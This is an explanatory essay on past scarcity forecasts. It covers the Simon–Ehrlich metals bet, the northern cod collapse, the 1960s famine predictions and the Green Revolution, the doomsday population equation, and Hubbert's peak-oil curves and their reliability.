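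Whether Simon won on nickel and chromium depended on when the bet ended. Nickel producers closed operations during the slump, and when demand for stainless steel surged, the monthly price rose from $1.60 a pound at the beginning of 1987 to $8.17 in April 1988. Ferrochromium, the alloy that steelmakers buy, cost $1,609 a ton in 1989 and $1,017 a year later. If the bet had ended in 1989, Simon would have lost on both metals.

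Recession, Chinese exports and the failure of the tin council explain most of the result, and substitution explains a smaller part. Some of the excess capacity still supports Simon's theory, because companies had built it in response to the high prices of the 1970s, although the timing was lucky for him.

### The same bet in other decades

RealClearMarkets, in an article otherwise hostile to Ehrlich, argues that a bet from 1970 to 1980 would have gone much better for him, because 1980 was the peak of a commodity boom. The real price of tin did more than double in the 1970s, but the real price of copper fell by about 18 percent.

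Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill*, repeated the bet for every possible starting year from 1900, using prices up to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61.6 percent of the 99 ten-year bets, with an average gain of 12.8 percent, and 59.5 percent of the 84 bets lasting 25 years. The decade that Ehrlich and Simon chose was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich, and the best for him was 1998 to 2008.

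These percentages are less conclusive than they look, because the 99 periods overlap and contain only about ten separate decades, and the data end near the top of another boom. The basket also favours Ehrlich when prices fluctuate without any trend. Suppose a $400 basket holds $200 each of two metals. If one metal doubles in price and the other halves, the basket is worth $500 and Ehrlich wins, even though the two changes cancel out in proportion.

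Other reruns give different answers because they use different periods or rules:

- McClintick and Emmett (2005) found that Simon would have won five of the ten decades of the twentieth century by large margins, and a single bet over the whole century.
- Knowledge Problem's *Simon V. Ehrlich, Again* reports a calculation by Paul Kedrosky in which Simon wins nearly all ten-year bets that start between 1980 and 1993, and Ehrlich wins the later ones.
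- Our World in Data compared each metal separately, decade by decade since 1900, and found that each man would have won about half the time.

The long-run data are better evidence than any ten-year bet. Our World in Data used U.S. Geological Survey prices for the five metals since 1900 and found that they swung widely around a fairly constant level, though chromium has tended to cost more in recent decades. Over the same period, annual production of copper grew 40-fold and that of nickel 250-fold. Martin Stuermer (2018), who studied mineral prices back to 1840, also found basically no trend. The economist David Jacks, however, reported in 2013 that real commodity prices in general had risen modestly since 1950. Simon's prediction that costs would not rise has been fairly accurate for these metals. But prices stayed nearly constant during a century of great technical progress, which means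 that progress had to offset poorer ore and rising demand.

Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, objects that prices measure only the scarcity of one resource relative to others and can't show absolute scarcity. The objection holds for the physical stock, which no price measures. But if every mineral became harder to obtain, miners would need more labour and machinery for each ton, and all mineral prices would probably rise relative to wages. Prices are therefore still a reasonable guide to how hard a material is to obtain now.

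*Care to Wager Again* describes a second bet that Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon in 1995, which he refused. Their fifteen measures included carbon dioxide in the air, the area of tropical forest and the ocean fish catch per person. Simon wanted to bet on human welfare and thought these were only indirect measures of it. The list still showed a gap in his argument. Nobody owns the air or the fish in the open sea, so a rising price may not give anyone a reason to conserve them.

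### The collapse of the northern cod

The economist H. Scott Gordon explained the problem in 1954. If anyone may fish, new boats keep joining as long as a day's catch is worth more than it costs. Let a boat's daily catch be q·X, where X is the fish stock and q depends on its equipment. At price p and a daily cost of c, boats stop joining when p·q·X = c, which leaves a stock of:

X = c / (p·q)

If the price doubles, the stock that remains is half as large. Better sonar and bigger nets, which raise q, also reduce the stock. Higher prices and better technology helped keep metals available, but here they make depletion worse. A fisher who leaves a cod in the water to breed can't expect to be the one who catches its offspring.

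Northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador had supplied an export trade for centuries before foreign factory trawlers arrived in the 1950s, when most of the fishing grounds were open to every country. The catch reached about 800,000 tons in 1968 and fell to about 140,000 tons by 1978. In 1977 Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles and set quotas, so the fishery was no longer fully open. The quotas were meant to let the stock recover, but they depended on knowing how many cod there were.

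Government scientists estimated the cod stock partly from their own surveys and partly from the catch rates of offshore trawlers. Cod gather in dense shoals even when few are left, and skippers can find them with sonar, so trawler catches stayed high while the stock shrank. Inshore fishers, who wait for the fish to come to the coast, complained in the 1980s that cod were fewer and smaller. An independent review they commissioned in 1986 criticised the official estimates.

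In 1989 the government's scientists concluded that they had greatly overestimated the stock, and advised a quota of 125,000 tons. The fisheries minister, who feared the effect on jobs, set it at 235,000. By mid-1992 the stock had fallen by more than 90 percent from its 1960s level. On 2 July John Crosbie, who had become fisheries minister in 1991, closed the fishery for what he expected to be two years. The closure put about 30,000 people out of work.

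Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that overfishing caused the cod collapse. Other researchers give more weight to unusually cold water and a shortage of capelin, the small fish that cod eat. Overfishing and these conditions may both have contributed, since a heavily fished stock is less able to survive several bad years. On either account, the quotas left too little margin for error.

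The cod barely recovered for two decades. Canada ended the moratorium only in 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tons. By then its scientists had revised their model and lowered the threshold below which they class the stock as critical. Conservation groups objected that the stock was still too weak.

Shoppers replaced cod with pollock and other white fish, and many Newfoundland boats turned to snow crab and shrimp. Within about a decade, their catch was worth more than the fishery had earned before the closure. But this substitution did not restore the cod, and many villages that had depended on processing it never regained the jobs. The province's population fell by more than a tenth in fifteen years. Markets can give customers a substitute while the depleted stock and the communities that relied on it suffer lasting damage.

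### Five conditions for adaptation

The metals and the cod differed in five ways that affected whether people responded in time.

| Condition | Metals | Northern cod |
|---|---|---|
| A visible signal | Buyers and mining companies could follow prices in exchanges and trade journals | Official estimates were too high until 1989, and prices did not reveal the size of the stock |
| Someone who gains by responding | Miners, recyclers and makers of other materials earned money from scarcity | A boat that held back lost income, and others could catch the fish |
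| An available remedy | New mines, scrap, and aluminium, plastic or ceramics for some uses | Lower quotas, at a high cost in jobs |
| Enough time | Existing mines and stocks kept factories supplied while companies built new capacity | Three years passed between the scientists' warning and the closure |
| Errors that can be reversed | Companies could close mines they did not need and open others | The stock stayed low for decades after the fishing stopped |

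Governments can sometimes create a condition that markets lack. Public research gave poor farmers new crop varieties that no company had much reason to develop for them, and Canada had the legal power to cut its cod quotas whether or not any fisher gained. Such action requires officials to accept a definite loss now to avoid a possible loss later, which the minister declined to do in 1989.

The conditions also depend on each other. When errors are reversible, people can wait for a shortage, pay high prices for a few years and correct the mistake, as molybdenum users did. Otherwise, they have to respond before the damage is obvious, so they need an earlier and more reliable signal than a high price.

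## The famine forecasts and the rise in harvests

The famine forecasters of the 1960s compared the growth rate of the population with that of the food supply. A population that grows at rate r doubles in ln(2)/r years, or about 35 years at 2 percent and 23 years at 3 percent. In *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich (1968) listed doubling times of 24 years for Kenya, 22 for Brazil and 20 for the Philippines. He pointed out that such a country must double its food, power, roads and doctors in that time just to stay as poor as it is. He expected at least 3.5 million people to starve to death in 1968, and far more within a decade.

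In the 1971 revised edition, Ehrlich raised the number to at least ten million a year throughout the 1970s and extended the famines into the 1980s. He had already used a longer period in December 1967, when he wrote in *New Scientist* that the famines would come between 1970 and 1985, according to a Reuters story that the Montreal Gazette printed as *American Scientist Sees Millions Dying of Hunger* (1967).

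The alarm about famine had a real cause. India's monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, and the United States shipped the country nine million tons of wheat in 1966, a quarter of the American crop. Food production per person fell by 2 percent worldwide that year.

William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, published *Famine 1975!* in 1967. They calculated that from 1975 American farmers would no longer grow enough surplus grain for every hungry country, and they expected little help from Canada, Australia or Argentina. They therefore proposed triage, the army surgeon's practice of sorting the wounded. The United States would abandon India, Egypt and Haiti as beyond saving, leave Libya and the Gambia to manage alone, and send its grain to countries such as Pakistan and Tunisia. Ehrlich also advised ending food shipments to India, whose imbalance between food and population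 he called "hopeless".

### Famine deaths since 1970

Famines that each killed more than 100,000 people caused about 130 million deaths between 1870 and 1970, and fewer than 9 million between 1970 and 2022, according to the World Peace Foundation's *Historical Trends in Famine Mortality*. The toll fell from about 13 million deaths a decade to 1.7 million. Because the average world population was almost three times as large in the later period, a person's yearly risk of dying in such a famine fell roughly twentyfold.

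Famine deaths fell suddenly. Human Progress' *Famines kill far fewer people today than they did in the past*, which reprints text from Our World in Data, reports that famines commonly killed over 10 million people a decade up to the 1960s, and have killed one to two million a decade since. Ehrlich was writing only a few years after the worst famine on record, which killed about 30 million people in China between 1959 and 1961. Its main cause was the government's Great Leap Forward, a forced reorganisation of farming and industry.

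Famine totals leave out people who die of chronic malnutrition in ordinary years, and Ehrlich's figure of ten million a year included many of them. The world death rate, which he had expected to rise, is therefore a better test of his forecast. It fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, according to Reason, even though the population was ageing. Daily calories per person rose by more than a third. Reason also reports that undernourishment fell from 37 to 8.2 percent. This exaggerates the improvement, because the first figure covers developing countries and the second appears to be the United Nations estimate for the whole world. In India, average calories rose more slowly, by about a fifth, from a very low level.

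Several famines did occur in the 1970s. Drought struck the Sahel and Ethiopia early in the decade, and the Ethiopian government hid the famine from the outside world. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge starved people on collective farms. The 1974 famine in Bangladesh looks most like what the forecasters had in mind, since the country was poor, crowded and flooded. But Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) cites research by Martin Ravallion, who found no significant drop in food production or in food available per person. Traders and households expected the floods to cause a shortage, so they bought and hoarded rice until labourers couldn't afford it. Prices in different districts also moved apart, a sign that rice was not reaching the places that needed it most. The economist Amartya Sen drew the general lesson that people starve when they can't afford food, even if the country has enough of it.

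Government responses also mattered. When harvests failed in the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972 and 1973, officials employed nearly five million people on public works at the peak, so they could buy grain brought in from elsewhere. Some people still died, but far fewer than in earlier droughts of that severity.

The World Peace Foundation's *Famine Datasets Methodological Annex* (2025) concludes that drought rarely causes famine without war or bad policy, and that population growth "is not a factor". But harvests grew faster than population over the period studied, so the finding doesn't show what would have happened if yields had stayed at their 1960 level.

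The world still has about four new great famines a decade, compared with five before 1950, and most now occur in Africa. Famine killed about as many people in the last five years of the foundation's data as in the whole of the 1990s. The civil war in Sudan has since added to the death toll.

### How the Green Revolution worked

The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yielding wheat and rice through Asia and Latin America from the mid-1960s. Traditional wheat is tall, and if farmers give it a lot of nitrogen, it grows a heavy head of grain and falls over before the harvest. Breeders shortened the plant with dwarfing genes from a Japanese wheat, Norin 10. American scientists crossed Norin 10 with their own varieties, and Norman Borlaug, a plant scientist working in Mexico for the Rockefeller Foundation, bred the genes into wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. The short plants stayed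 upright when heavily fertilised and put more of their growth into grain and less into straw.

Borlaug grew two generations of wheat a year at Mexican sites with different climates and day lengths, originally to save time. This selected plants that flowered regardless of day length, so Mexican seed also grew well in India and Pakistan. At the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines, breeders used a dwarf variety from Taiwan to do the same for rice.

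The seed was of limited use without water and fertiliser, which poor farmers had to buy months before they could sell any grain. Price supports were meant to protect them if the price of grain fell in the meantime. Suppose a field yields one ton with the old seed and 2.5 tons with the new, and the extra fertiliser and water cost as much as half a ton of grain at the old price. If the price holds, the farmer is left with the value of two tons. But if everyone's larger harvests halve the price, the 2.5 tons are worth only as much as 1.25 tons were before. After paying for the fertiliser and water, the farmer is left with the value of 0.75 tons, less than the one ton he earned with the old seed. In 1965 the Indian government set up a commission to recommend minimum prices and a corporation to buy grain.

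The table gives approximate yields in tons per hectare from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. The rice figures are for unmilled grain.

| Crop | 1961 | 1970 | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat, India | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Wheat, Pakistan | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Rice, India | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Rice, Pakistan | 1.4 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

India's population tripled over these six decades and its wheat harvest grew about tenfold, because farmers also more than doubled the area they planted.

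Unlike scarce metals, developing wheat for Asian smallholders offered companies little profit, because the farmers had little money and could replant saved seed. According to *Book Review*, a 1968 socialist review of *Famine 1975!*, 95 percent of the world's agricultural research spending went to rich countries, and the results did not suit tropical soils. Foundations and governments funded the missing research. Prices still mattered afterwards, since farmers adopted the seed and dug wells for profit, but the state had set many of those prices.

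The gains had drawbacks and limits. Farmers in the Indian Punjab have pumped groundwater faster than rain replaces it, and the new varieties helped much less in Africa, where farmers had little irrigation and grew many other crops. Ehrlich wrote in 1971 that the new varieties could give the world "only a decade or two" in which to stop population growth. Borlaug said in his 1970 Nobel lecture that the Green Revolution could provide enough food for three decades, and that people also had to curb population growth.

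### Whether the warnings averted the famines

Defenders of the forecasters sometimes say that the famines failed to come because people listened. The dates are against it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1943–44 | The Rockefeller Foundation starts its Mexican programme, and Borlaug joins |
| 1959 | A Ford Foundation team warns that India faces a food crisis by the mid-1960s |
| 1960 | The two foundations set up the rice institute in the Philippines |
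| 1962–63 | Mexico releases semi-dwarf wheat, and Borlaug visits India |
| 1966 | India imports 18,000 tons of Mexican seed wheat |
| 1967 | The Paddocks publish *Famine 1975!* |
| Spring 1968 | India harvests about 16.5 million tons of wheat; the previous record was about 12.3 million |
| May 1968 | Ballantine prints the first copies of *The Population Bomb* |

William Gaud, the head of the American aid agency, coined the term "Green Revolution" in March 1968, two months before Ehrlich's book came out. Good rains account for part of India's 1968 harvest, but the country's wheat crop kept growing and passed 23 million tons in 1971.

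Earlier fears of famine helped to bring about the research. Population books such as William Vogt's *Road to Survival* (1948) had alarmed foundation officials, who also worried that hungry countries would turn communist. The phrase "population bomb" came from a 1954 pamphlet, of which the Hugh Moore Fund distributed more than two million copies. Pierre Desrochers, a geographer at the University of Toronto, calls Ehrlich's book the latest in a long line and says it drew little attention at first. In 1966, before either famous forecast, President Lyndon Johnson was using wheat shipments to push India into supporting its farmers and family planning. So the warnings of the 1940s and 1950s, rather than the two later forecasts, helped to prevent the famines they predicted.

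The famous forecasters knew about the response and judged it too small. The Paddocks had heard of Borlaug's wheat but thought it inadequate to save India, according to The PorPor Books Blog. The forecasters underestimated how quickly farmers would take up a remedy that breeders had already produced, which is a different mistake from leaving adaptation out. If Washington had followed their advice and abandoned India, people might have died because of the forecast.

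The later warnings may still have done some good. Donors created a permanent network of crop research centres in 1971, when public alarm was high. For a while, the forecasts seemed to be coming true. Grain prices roughly tripled between 1972 and 1974, after poor harvests and large Soviet purchases, and the triage proposal came back. Berg (1975) drafted a reply, *Fear of Trying*, at the World Bank.

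### Coercion in the name of the warnings

India's government declared a state of emergency in 1975, and Sanjay Gandhi, the prime minister's son, pressed officials to meet sterilisation quotas. Doctors sterilised more than 8 million people in 1976 and 1977, most of them men. Demsas (2026) notes in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* that officials sometimes required people to be sterilised to get ration cards. In Delhi, officials did the same with housing plots. An official inquiry later recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Anger at the campaign contributed to the government's election defeat in March 1977.

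Ehrlich had argued for coercion of this kind. In *The Population Bomb* he wrote that the United States should have pressed India to sterilise all men with three or more children, and offered helicopters and surgical instruments. Demsas writes that the starvation never came "but the policies he advocated for did". The policies did follow his book, but there is little evidence that the book caused them. India was already paying people to be sterilised and setting targets for it before the book came out in 1968, and foreign donors had encouraged both. Matthew Connelly's history *Fatal Misconception* (2008) traces the campaigns to a movement of foundations, UN agencies and national officials that had been growing for decades. Ehrlich popularised the movement's fears and helped to make compulsion respectable, but Indian politicians ordered the campaign.

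*The Limits to Growth* may have influenced policy more directly in China. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues that in 1978 Song Jian, a missile scientist, met European researchers working in the book's tradition, and that his population projections persuaded China's leaders to adopt the one-child policy. Other scholars reply that the party had already largely decided on strict birth limits.

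Ehrlich opens *The Population Bomb* by mistaking a city's crowding for overpopulation. He describes a taxi ride through a packed Delhi slum in 1966 that gave him "the feel of overpopulation". Delhi then had about 2.8 million people and Paris about 8 million, as Smithsonian Magazine points out, and Delhi was growing mainly because people were moving there for work.

Birth rates have since fallen in most of the world, including in countries that never forced anyone to have fewer children. Brazilian women had nearly six children on average in the 1960s and now have fewer than two.

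### The doomsday equation

This fall in birth rates also defeated the strangest population forecast of the period. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, a paper by three researchers in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ and fitted them to:

N = K / (T − t)^k

Here N is the population in year t. The best fit had K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and T = 2026.87, give or take five and a half years. As t approaches T, the denominator approaches zero and the population grows without limit. Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues gave the date as Friday, 13 November 2026, partly as a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

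If k is exactly 1, the equation is the solution of:

dN/dt = N² / K

In ordinary exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Here the growth rate per person, N/K, rises with the population, so each doubling takes half of the time that remains until T. Von Foerster and colleagues justified the rising rate by arguing that people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population is better at overcoming natural hazards. The economist Michael Kremer gave a fuller explanation in 1993. If more people have more ideas, technology improves faster as the population grows. If each improvement also makes it possible to feed proportionally more people, the growth rate per person is proportional to the population, as in the equation above.

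The curve came within about 7 percent of the data on average. But estimates for ancient times are rough, and *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) found that this rapid form of growth began only around 1700. A similar curve still fits the data from then until 2000, with T in 2030.

Researchers disagree about when population growth stopped following the original curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) puts the change only a few years after 1960, while *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) puts it in the late 1970s. Yet Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, writes that the population was still ahead of the prediction in 1994. Calculating the curve's values explains most of the difference.

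| Year | Population on the curve | Actual population | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | Nearly 2% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | About 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% | About 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | About 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | About 1% |

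The population's actual growth rate peaked in the 1960s and fell below the curve's rate in about 1975. But the population had started above the curve, so the curve did not overtake it until the 1990s. For twenty years, anyone who checked only the total population would have thought the equation was still accurate.

Population growth slowed because people chose to have smaller families as they became richer and better educated and more of their children survived, not because food ran out. Contraception made this choice easier, and more technology no longer meant more births. Von Foerster and colleagues correctly predicted that food production would keep up for generations, and joked that their descendants would be "squeezed to death" instead. They also made their forecast conditional on growth continuing as before, and used it to argue for families of just over two children. The world now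 has about 8.3 billion people, according to *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026).

### Ehrlich's defence and the dispute after his death

In *The Population Bomb Revisited*, written forty years after the original book, Ehrlich and Ehrlich (2009) called its basic message "even more important today". Paul Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had written much of the original without credit, conceded that its scenarios were far off, especially in their timing, because they had underestimated the resilience of the world system. They said they had never meant the scenarios as predictions. In one scenario, reprinted in Gizmodo's *The Population Bomb Scenario 3 (1970)*, the United States cuts off food to India and Egypt in 1974.

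This is a fair defence of the scenarios, which the Ehrlichs had labelled as stories. It doesn't cover the prologue, which Ehrlich wrote in his own voice as a plain forecast. He conceded there that growing more food could save many lives, but only as "a stay of execution".

Ehrlich died in March 2026, aged 93. The New York Times wrote in its obituary that critics had faulted his predictions when they "proved premature", and the columnist in the Los Angeles Times asked which were merely early. Calling the famine forecasts premature implies that the famines are still coming for the reason he gave, which is hard to maintain because population growth has halved and harvests have outpaced it for half a century. War, climate change or exhausted groundwater could still cause famines, but such famines would not confirm a forecast of runaway population growth.

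The argument started again on 18 November, when the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that called Ehrlich a visionary. According to Demsas, it gave *The Population Bomb* one paragraph and put the words "failed predictions" in quotation marks. She objected that the journal had dwelt on his butterfly research and left out his support for forced sterilisation. She was right to object to the omission, because the book made him famous and its proposals concerned millions of people. But her title is too strong, because Ehrlich's research with the botanist Peter Raven on how butterflies and plants evolve in response to each other, published in 1964, is still a foundation of the field.

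## How a Hubbert curve dates the peak of oil production

M. King Hubbert's curve for oil has a built-in limit, the total amount that people will ever extract, whereas the doomsday equation let the population grow without limit until a fixed date. Hubbert used his curve to predict the year when output would stop rising, which comes long before the last barrel is extracted.

In *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, Hubbert (1956) drew a curve of future American oil output by hand on a grid, using two facts about any finite resource. Output starts at zero and must eventually return to zero, and the area under a graph of yearly output equals the total extracted.

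Each rectangle of the grid stood for 25 billion barrels. Hubbert put the ultimately recoverable resource at 150 billion barrels, so the area under the curve had to equal six rectangles. Producers had already extracted just over two rectangles' worth, output was still rising, and he needed room for a long decline because old fields empty slowly. He found it almost impossible to draw a curve that met these conditions and peaked much later than 1965. When he added 50 billion barrels, as much as eight fields the size of East Texas, the peak moved only to about 1970.

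### From a drawing to an equation

In 1959 Hubbert adopted a formula, the logistic curve, which biologists already used for populations that grow until they run out of room:

dQ/dt = rQ(1 − Q/U)

Here Q is all the oil produced so far, dQ/dt is output per year, U is the ultimately recoverable resource, and r is the initial growth rate. The bracket is the share of U still in the ground. At first this share is close to 1, and output grows by about r a year. As the share shrinks, growth slows and output then declines.

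Hubbert never explained in detail why oil should follow this formula. In *Methods of forecasting future oil supply* (2009), Adam Brandt, an energy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a simple argument for it that two other researchers made in 2006. They reasoned that each discovery teaches geologists where to look next, so the rate of discovery rises with the amount already found. But each discovery also leaves less to find. Multiplying the two effects gives the logistic equation. The argument is about discoveries, so it applies to output only if companies develop new fields promptly.

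To find the peak, write output as rQ − rQ²/U. Its derivative with respect to Q is r − 2rQ/U, which is zero when Q = U/2. Output therefore peaks when half of the recoverable oil is gone, at a level of rU/4. If people have produced Q₀ barrels by year t₀, solving the equation gives the date:

peak year = t₀ + ln((U − Q₀)/Q₀) / r

This formula needs a value for U. Hubbert also found a way to estimate U from production figures alone, by dividing both sides of the logistic equation by Q:

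(dQ/dt)/Q = r − (r/U)·Q

An analyst plots each year's output divided by Q on the vertical axis against Q on the horizontal axis, and extends the resulting straight line until it reaches zero, where Q equals U. The geologist Kenneth Deffeyes popularized the technique in the 2000s. Stuart Staniford, a writer on the website The Oil Drum, named it Hubbert linearization, according to Resilience's *M. King Hubbert’s Lower 48 Prediction Revisited*.

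Suppose a country has produced 50 billion barrels and its yearly output is 4.5 percent of that. When it has produced 60 billion, the ratio has fallen to 4.2 percent. A line through these two points falls 0.3 percentage points for every 10 billion barrels, so it reaches zero at 200 billion. But if output at the later date had been only 2.4 percent higher, the ratio would have been 4.3 percent and the line would have reached zero at 275 billion. With many years of data, an error in one year matters less, but a boom or a recession can still change the line's slope for years.

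### Dates for the United States

The table applies the formula to the United States at the beginning of 1956, when producers had extracted about 52 billion barrels. It is an illustration, not Hubbert's own calculation. One column uses an r of 6 percent a year. The next uses the value of r that makes the curve pass through actual 1955 output, 2.42 billion barrels.

| U, billion barrels | Peak with r = 6% | Peak with r matched to 1955 output | Hubbert's drawing |
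|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1967 | 1965 | About 1965 |
| 200 | 1973 | 1973 | About 1970 |
| 300 | 1982 | 1984 | Not drawn |

With r at 6 percent and U at 150 billion barrels, the formula gives a peak of only 2.25 billion barrels a year, less than the country was already producing. Choosing r to match 1955 output fixes this and reproduces Hubbert's peak date of 1965.

Doubling U from 150 to 300 billion barrels delays the peak by only 15 years at 6 percent growth, for the same reason that extra reserves added so few years in *The Limits to Growth*. A forecaster can therefore misjudge U by a few percent and still get nearly the right date. But an error of 100 percent could put the date off by 15 years, and estimates of American oil differed by more than 100 percent.

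### The peak of 1970

American oil output peaked in November 1970 at about 10 million barrels a day. Output for the year totaled 3.5 billion barrels, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *World peak oil production still years away*. Hubbert's higher curve peaked in the right year but at 3 billion barrels, so actual output was about 17 percent above it. His lower curve, based on the total he had estimated from geologists' figures, peaked five years too early. The United States has since produced well over 200 billion barrels, more than either curve allowed for.

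The forecast was still a notable success, because government geologists expected far more oil. One of them, A. D. Zapp, put U at 590 billion barrels. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* quotes a 1962 letter in which Vincent McKelvey, who later devised the diagram of reserves and resources, called this estimate conservative. With U at 590 billion barrels and r at 6 percent, the formula gives a peak in about 1995.

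Zapp had assumed that exploratory drilling would keep finding as much oil per well. Hubbert replied in 1967 that discoveries per foot drilled had been falling steeply, and from this trend he estimated U at about 170 billion barrels. A later critic showed that Hubbert's statistical method gave too much weight to the last and least certain figure. But Hubbert was right that companies had already found many of the largest and easiest fields.

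Other forecasters reached similar dates without Hubbert's curve. Eugene Ayres predicted in 1953 that American output would peak in 1960 if U was 100 billion barrels and in 1970 if it was 200 billion. A month before Hubbert presented his paper, analysts at Chase Manhattan Bank published a graph with a peak in 1970. A reasonable estimate of U seems to have mattered more than the choice of curve.

Hubbert also benefited from events outside his model. Texas regulators limited production to support the price, and between 1957 and 1968 kept more than half of the state's capacity idle. Robert Kaufmann and Cutler Cleveland reconstructed American output from 1938 to 1991 using production costs, prices and the regulators' decisions. They concluded that these factors had happened to produce a nearly symmetrical curve, and that "in effect, Hubbert got lucky." With different prices or regulations, production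 from the same reserves could have peaked in another year.

### Forecasts for the world

Hubbert applied the method to the whole world in the same 1956 paper, and other forecasters followed him, with larger estimates of U.

| Forecast | Assumed U, billion barrels | Date of the world peak |
|---|---|---|
| Hubbert, 1956 | 1,250 | About 2000 |
| Hubbert, 1969 | 1,350 or 2,100 | About 1990 or about 2000 |
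| Campbell and Laherrère, 1998 | About 1,800 | Before 2010 |
| US Energy Information Administration, 2000 | About 3,000 | 2016 or 2037 |
| Deffeyes, 2005 | About 2,000 | Late 2005 |

Hubbert's 1956 estimate for the world was far too low. He expected output to peak at about 14 billion barrels a year, two and a half times the mid-1950s rate, but by 1977 the world was using about 22 billion. He also expected the world to produce 1,250 billion barrels in total. *Global Oil Depletion*, a review for the UK Energy Research Centre (Sorrell, Speirs and colleagues, 2009), reports that 1,128 billion barrels of conventional oil had been produced by the end of 2007. At about 30 billion barrels a year, cumulative production passed Hubbert's total in about 2012.

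Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère estimated in 1998 that the world had used about 800 of its 1,800 billion barrels and would reach the halfway point within a few years. They based U on industry records of individual fields, which they trusted more than the reserves that governments declared. Deffeyes used the straight line, which gave a total of about 2,000 billion barrels and a halfway point at the end of 2005. *In Defense of the Hubbert Linearization Method* (Brown and Khebab, 2007) concluded from the same technique that both the world and Saudi Arabia were probably already in terminal decline. Saudi output later rose well above its 2007 level.

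The two dates from the Energy Information Administration show that U alone doesn't determine when output peaks. Both assume that output grows by 2 percent a year before the peak. In the 2016 case, output then falls by 2 percent a year. In the 2037 case, producers keep raising output until only ten years' supply is left, and output then falls by about 10 percent a year.

Sorrell and colleagues tried a wide range of totals and shapes, and got peaks for conventional oil between 2009 and 2031. They calculated that an extra billion barrels delays the world peak by only a few days. At that rate, adding about 24 billion barrels, as much oil as Britain has ever produced, would delay it by a few months. But the published estimates of U that they collected ranged from 2,000 to 4,300 billion barrels, and an error of 1,000 billion would move the date by more than a decade.

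### Why estimates of U keep changing

Campbell raised his estimate of the world's U from 1,575 billion barrels in 1989 to 1,950 billion in 2002. Morris Adelman and Michael Lynch argued that forecasters were wrong to treat U as a fixed amount, which was a deeper mistake than underestimating it. Like reserves, U increases as prices rise and recovery improves.

In *HUBBERT’S UNRELIABILITY*, published in Oil & Gas Journal, the energy analyst Richard Nehring tested Hubbert's method on two old American oil regions, one of them the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico. Using discovery figures up to 1964, the method gave a total yield for the basin of 19 billion barrels, or 27.5 billion after an allowance for growth in the estimates for known fields. With figures up to 2000, the estimate was 37 percent larger, so even a forecaster who allowed for growth in 1964 would have allowed for too little.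 Most of the increase came from pumping carbon dioxide into large old fields to push out more oil. This technique does not suit every field, so the Permian Basin may be an extreme case.

Past production data often cannot determine U, especially before output nears its peak, because very different totals fit almost equally well. A researcher who rebuilt Hubbert's 1962 data set tried totals from 150 to 600 billion barrels, and R², the usual measure of fit (1 is perfect), stayed between 0.9946 and 0.9991. Another researcher fitted the logistic curve to world production before 1970 without setting a limit on U and got about 2.6 million billion barrels, roughly a thousand times the estimates of government geologists.

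Sorrell and colleagues tested three ways of estimating U: the straight line, a curve fitted to discoveries over time, and a curve fitted to discoveries against the number of exploratory wells. They applied them to ten oil-producing regions, which they didn't name because the data were confidential. They counted two estimates as consistent if they differed by less than 20 percent of the oil already produced or discovered. All three estimates were consistent in only one region.

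They also fitted discoveries with both a logistic curve and a similar but lopsided one, and the two values of U differed on average by 59 percent of all the oil discovered so far. R² differed by an average of only 0.001, so there was almost no basis in the fit for preferring one value to the other.

The straight line did especially badly and tended to give too low a total. In six of the ten regions, it bent upwards when companies opened new areas or developed new kinds of field. Extending the line before the bend would have given a much smaller total. Five of the regions had already passed their peak in output and nine had passed their peak in discoveries, so the problem was not confined to young regions.

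Hubbert had described a bend of this kind in 1956. In Illinois, geologists first searched where rock showed at the surface, and output then declined for about 25 years. In 1937 companies began using the seismograph, which revealed structures under the glacial soil, and by 1940 output had reached a second, much higher peak. Laherrère later modeled such cases as the sum of several curves, one for each wave of exploration. Adding curves improves the fit to past production, but nobody can tell from past production whether another wave is coming.

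### The shape of the decline

A logistic curve falls as quickly as it rises, so it peaks when exactly half of U has been produced. In *Testing Hubbert*, Brandt (2006) checked this assumption of symmetry on 139 production records, for regions ranging from single American states to continents. He compared a Gaussian (normal) curve, which is close to the logistic one, with straight-line growth and decline and with growth and decline at a constant percentage.

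Sixteen regions fitted none of these models, because their output had several peaks far apart or moved erratically. Among the other 123, the bell curve fitted best in 59, straight lines and constant percentages in 26 each, and 12 were too close to call. The bell curve was therefore the most useful of the three symmetrical shapes, but it fitted best in fewer than half of the regions.

Brandt then allowed production to rise and fall at different rates. Only 74 regions had enough data after their peak for this test. The symmetrical bell curve now fitted best in only 5 of them, and the lopsided bell curve in 14. The most successful model, growth at one constant percentage rate followed by decline at another, fitted best in 25. The scoring penalised models with more adjustable numbers, so the extra flexibility of the asymmetrical models alone does not explain the result.

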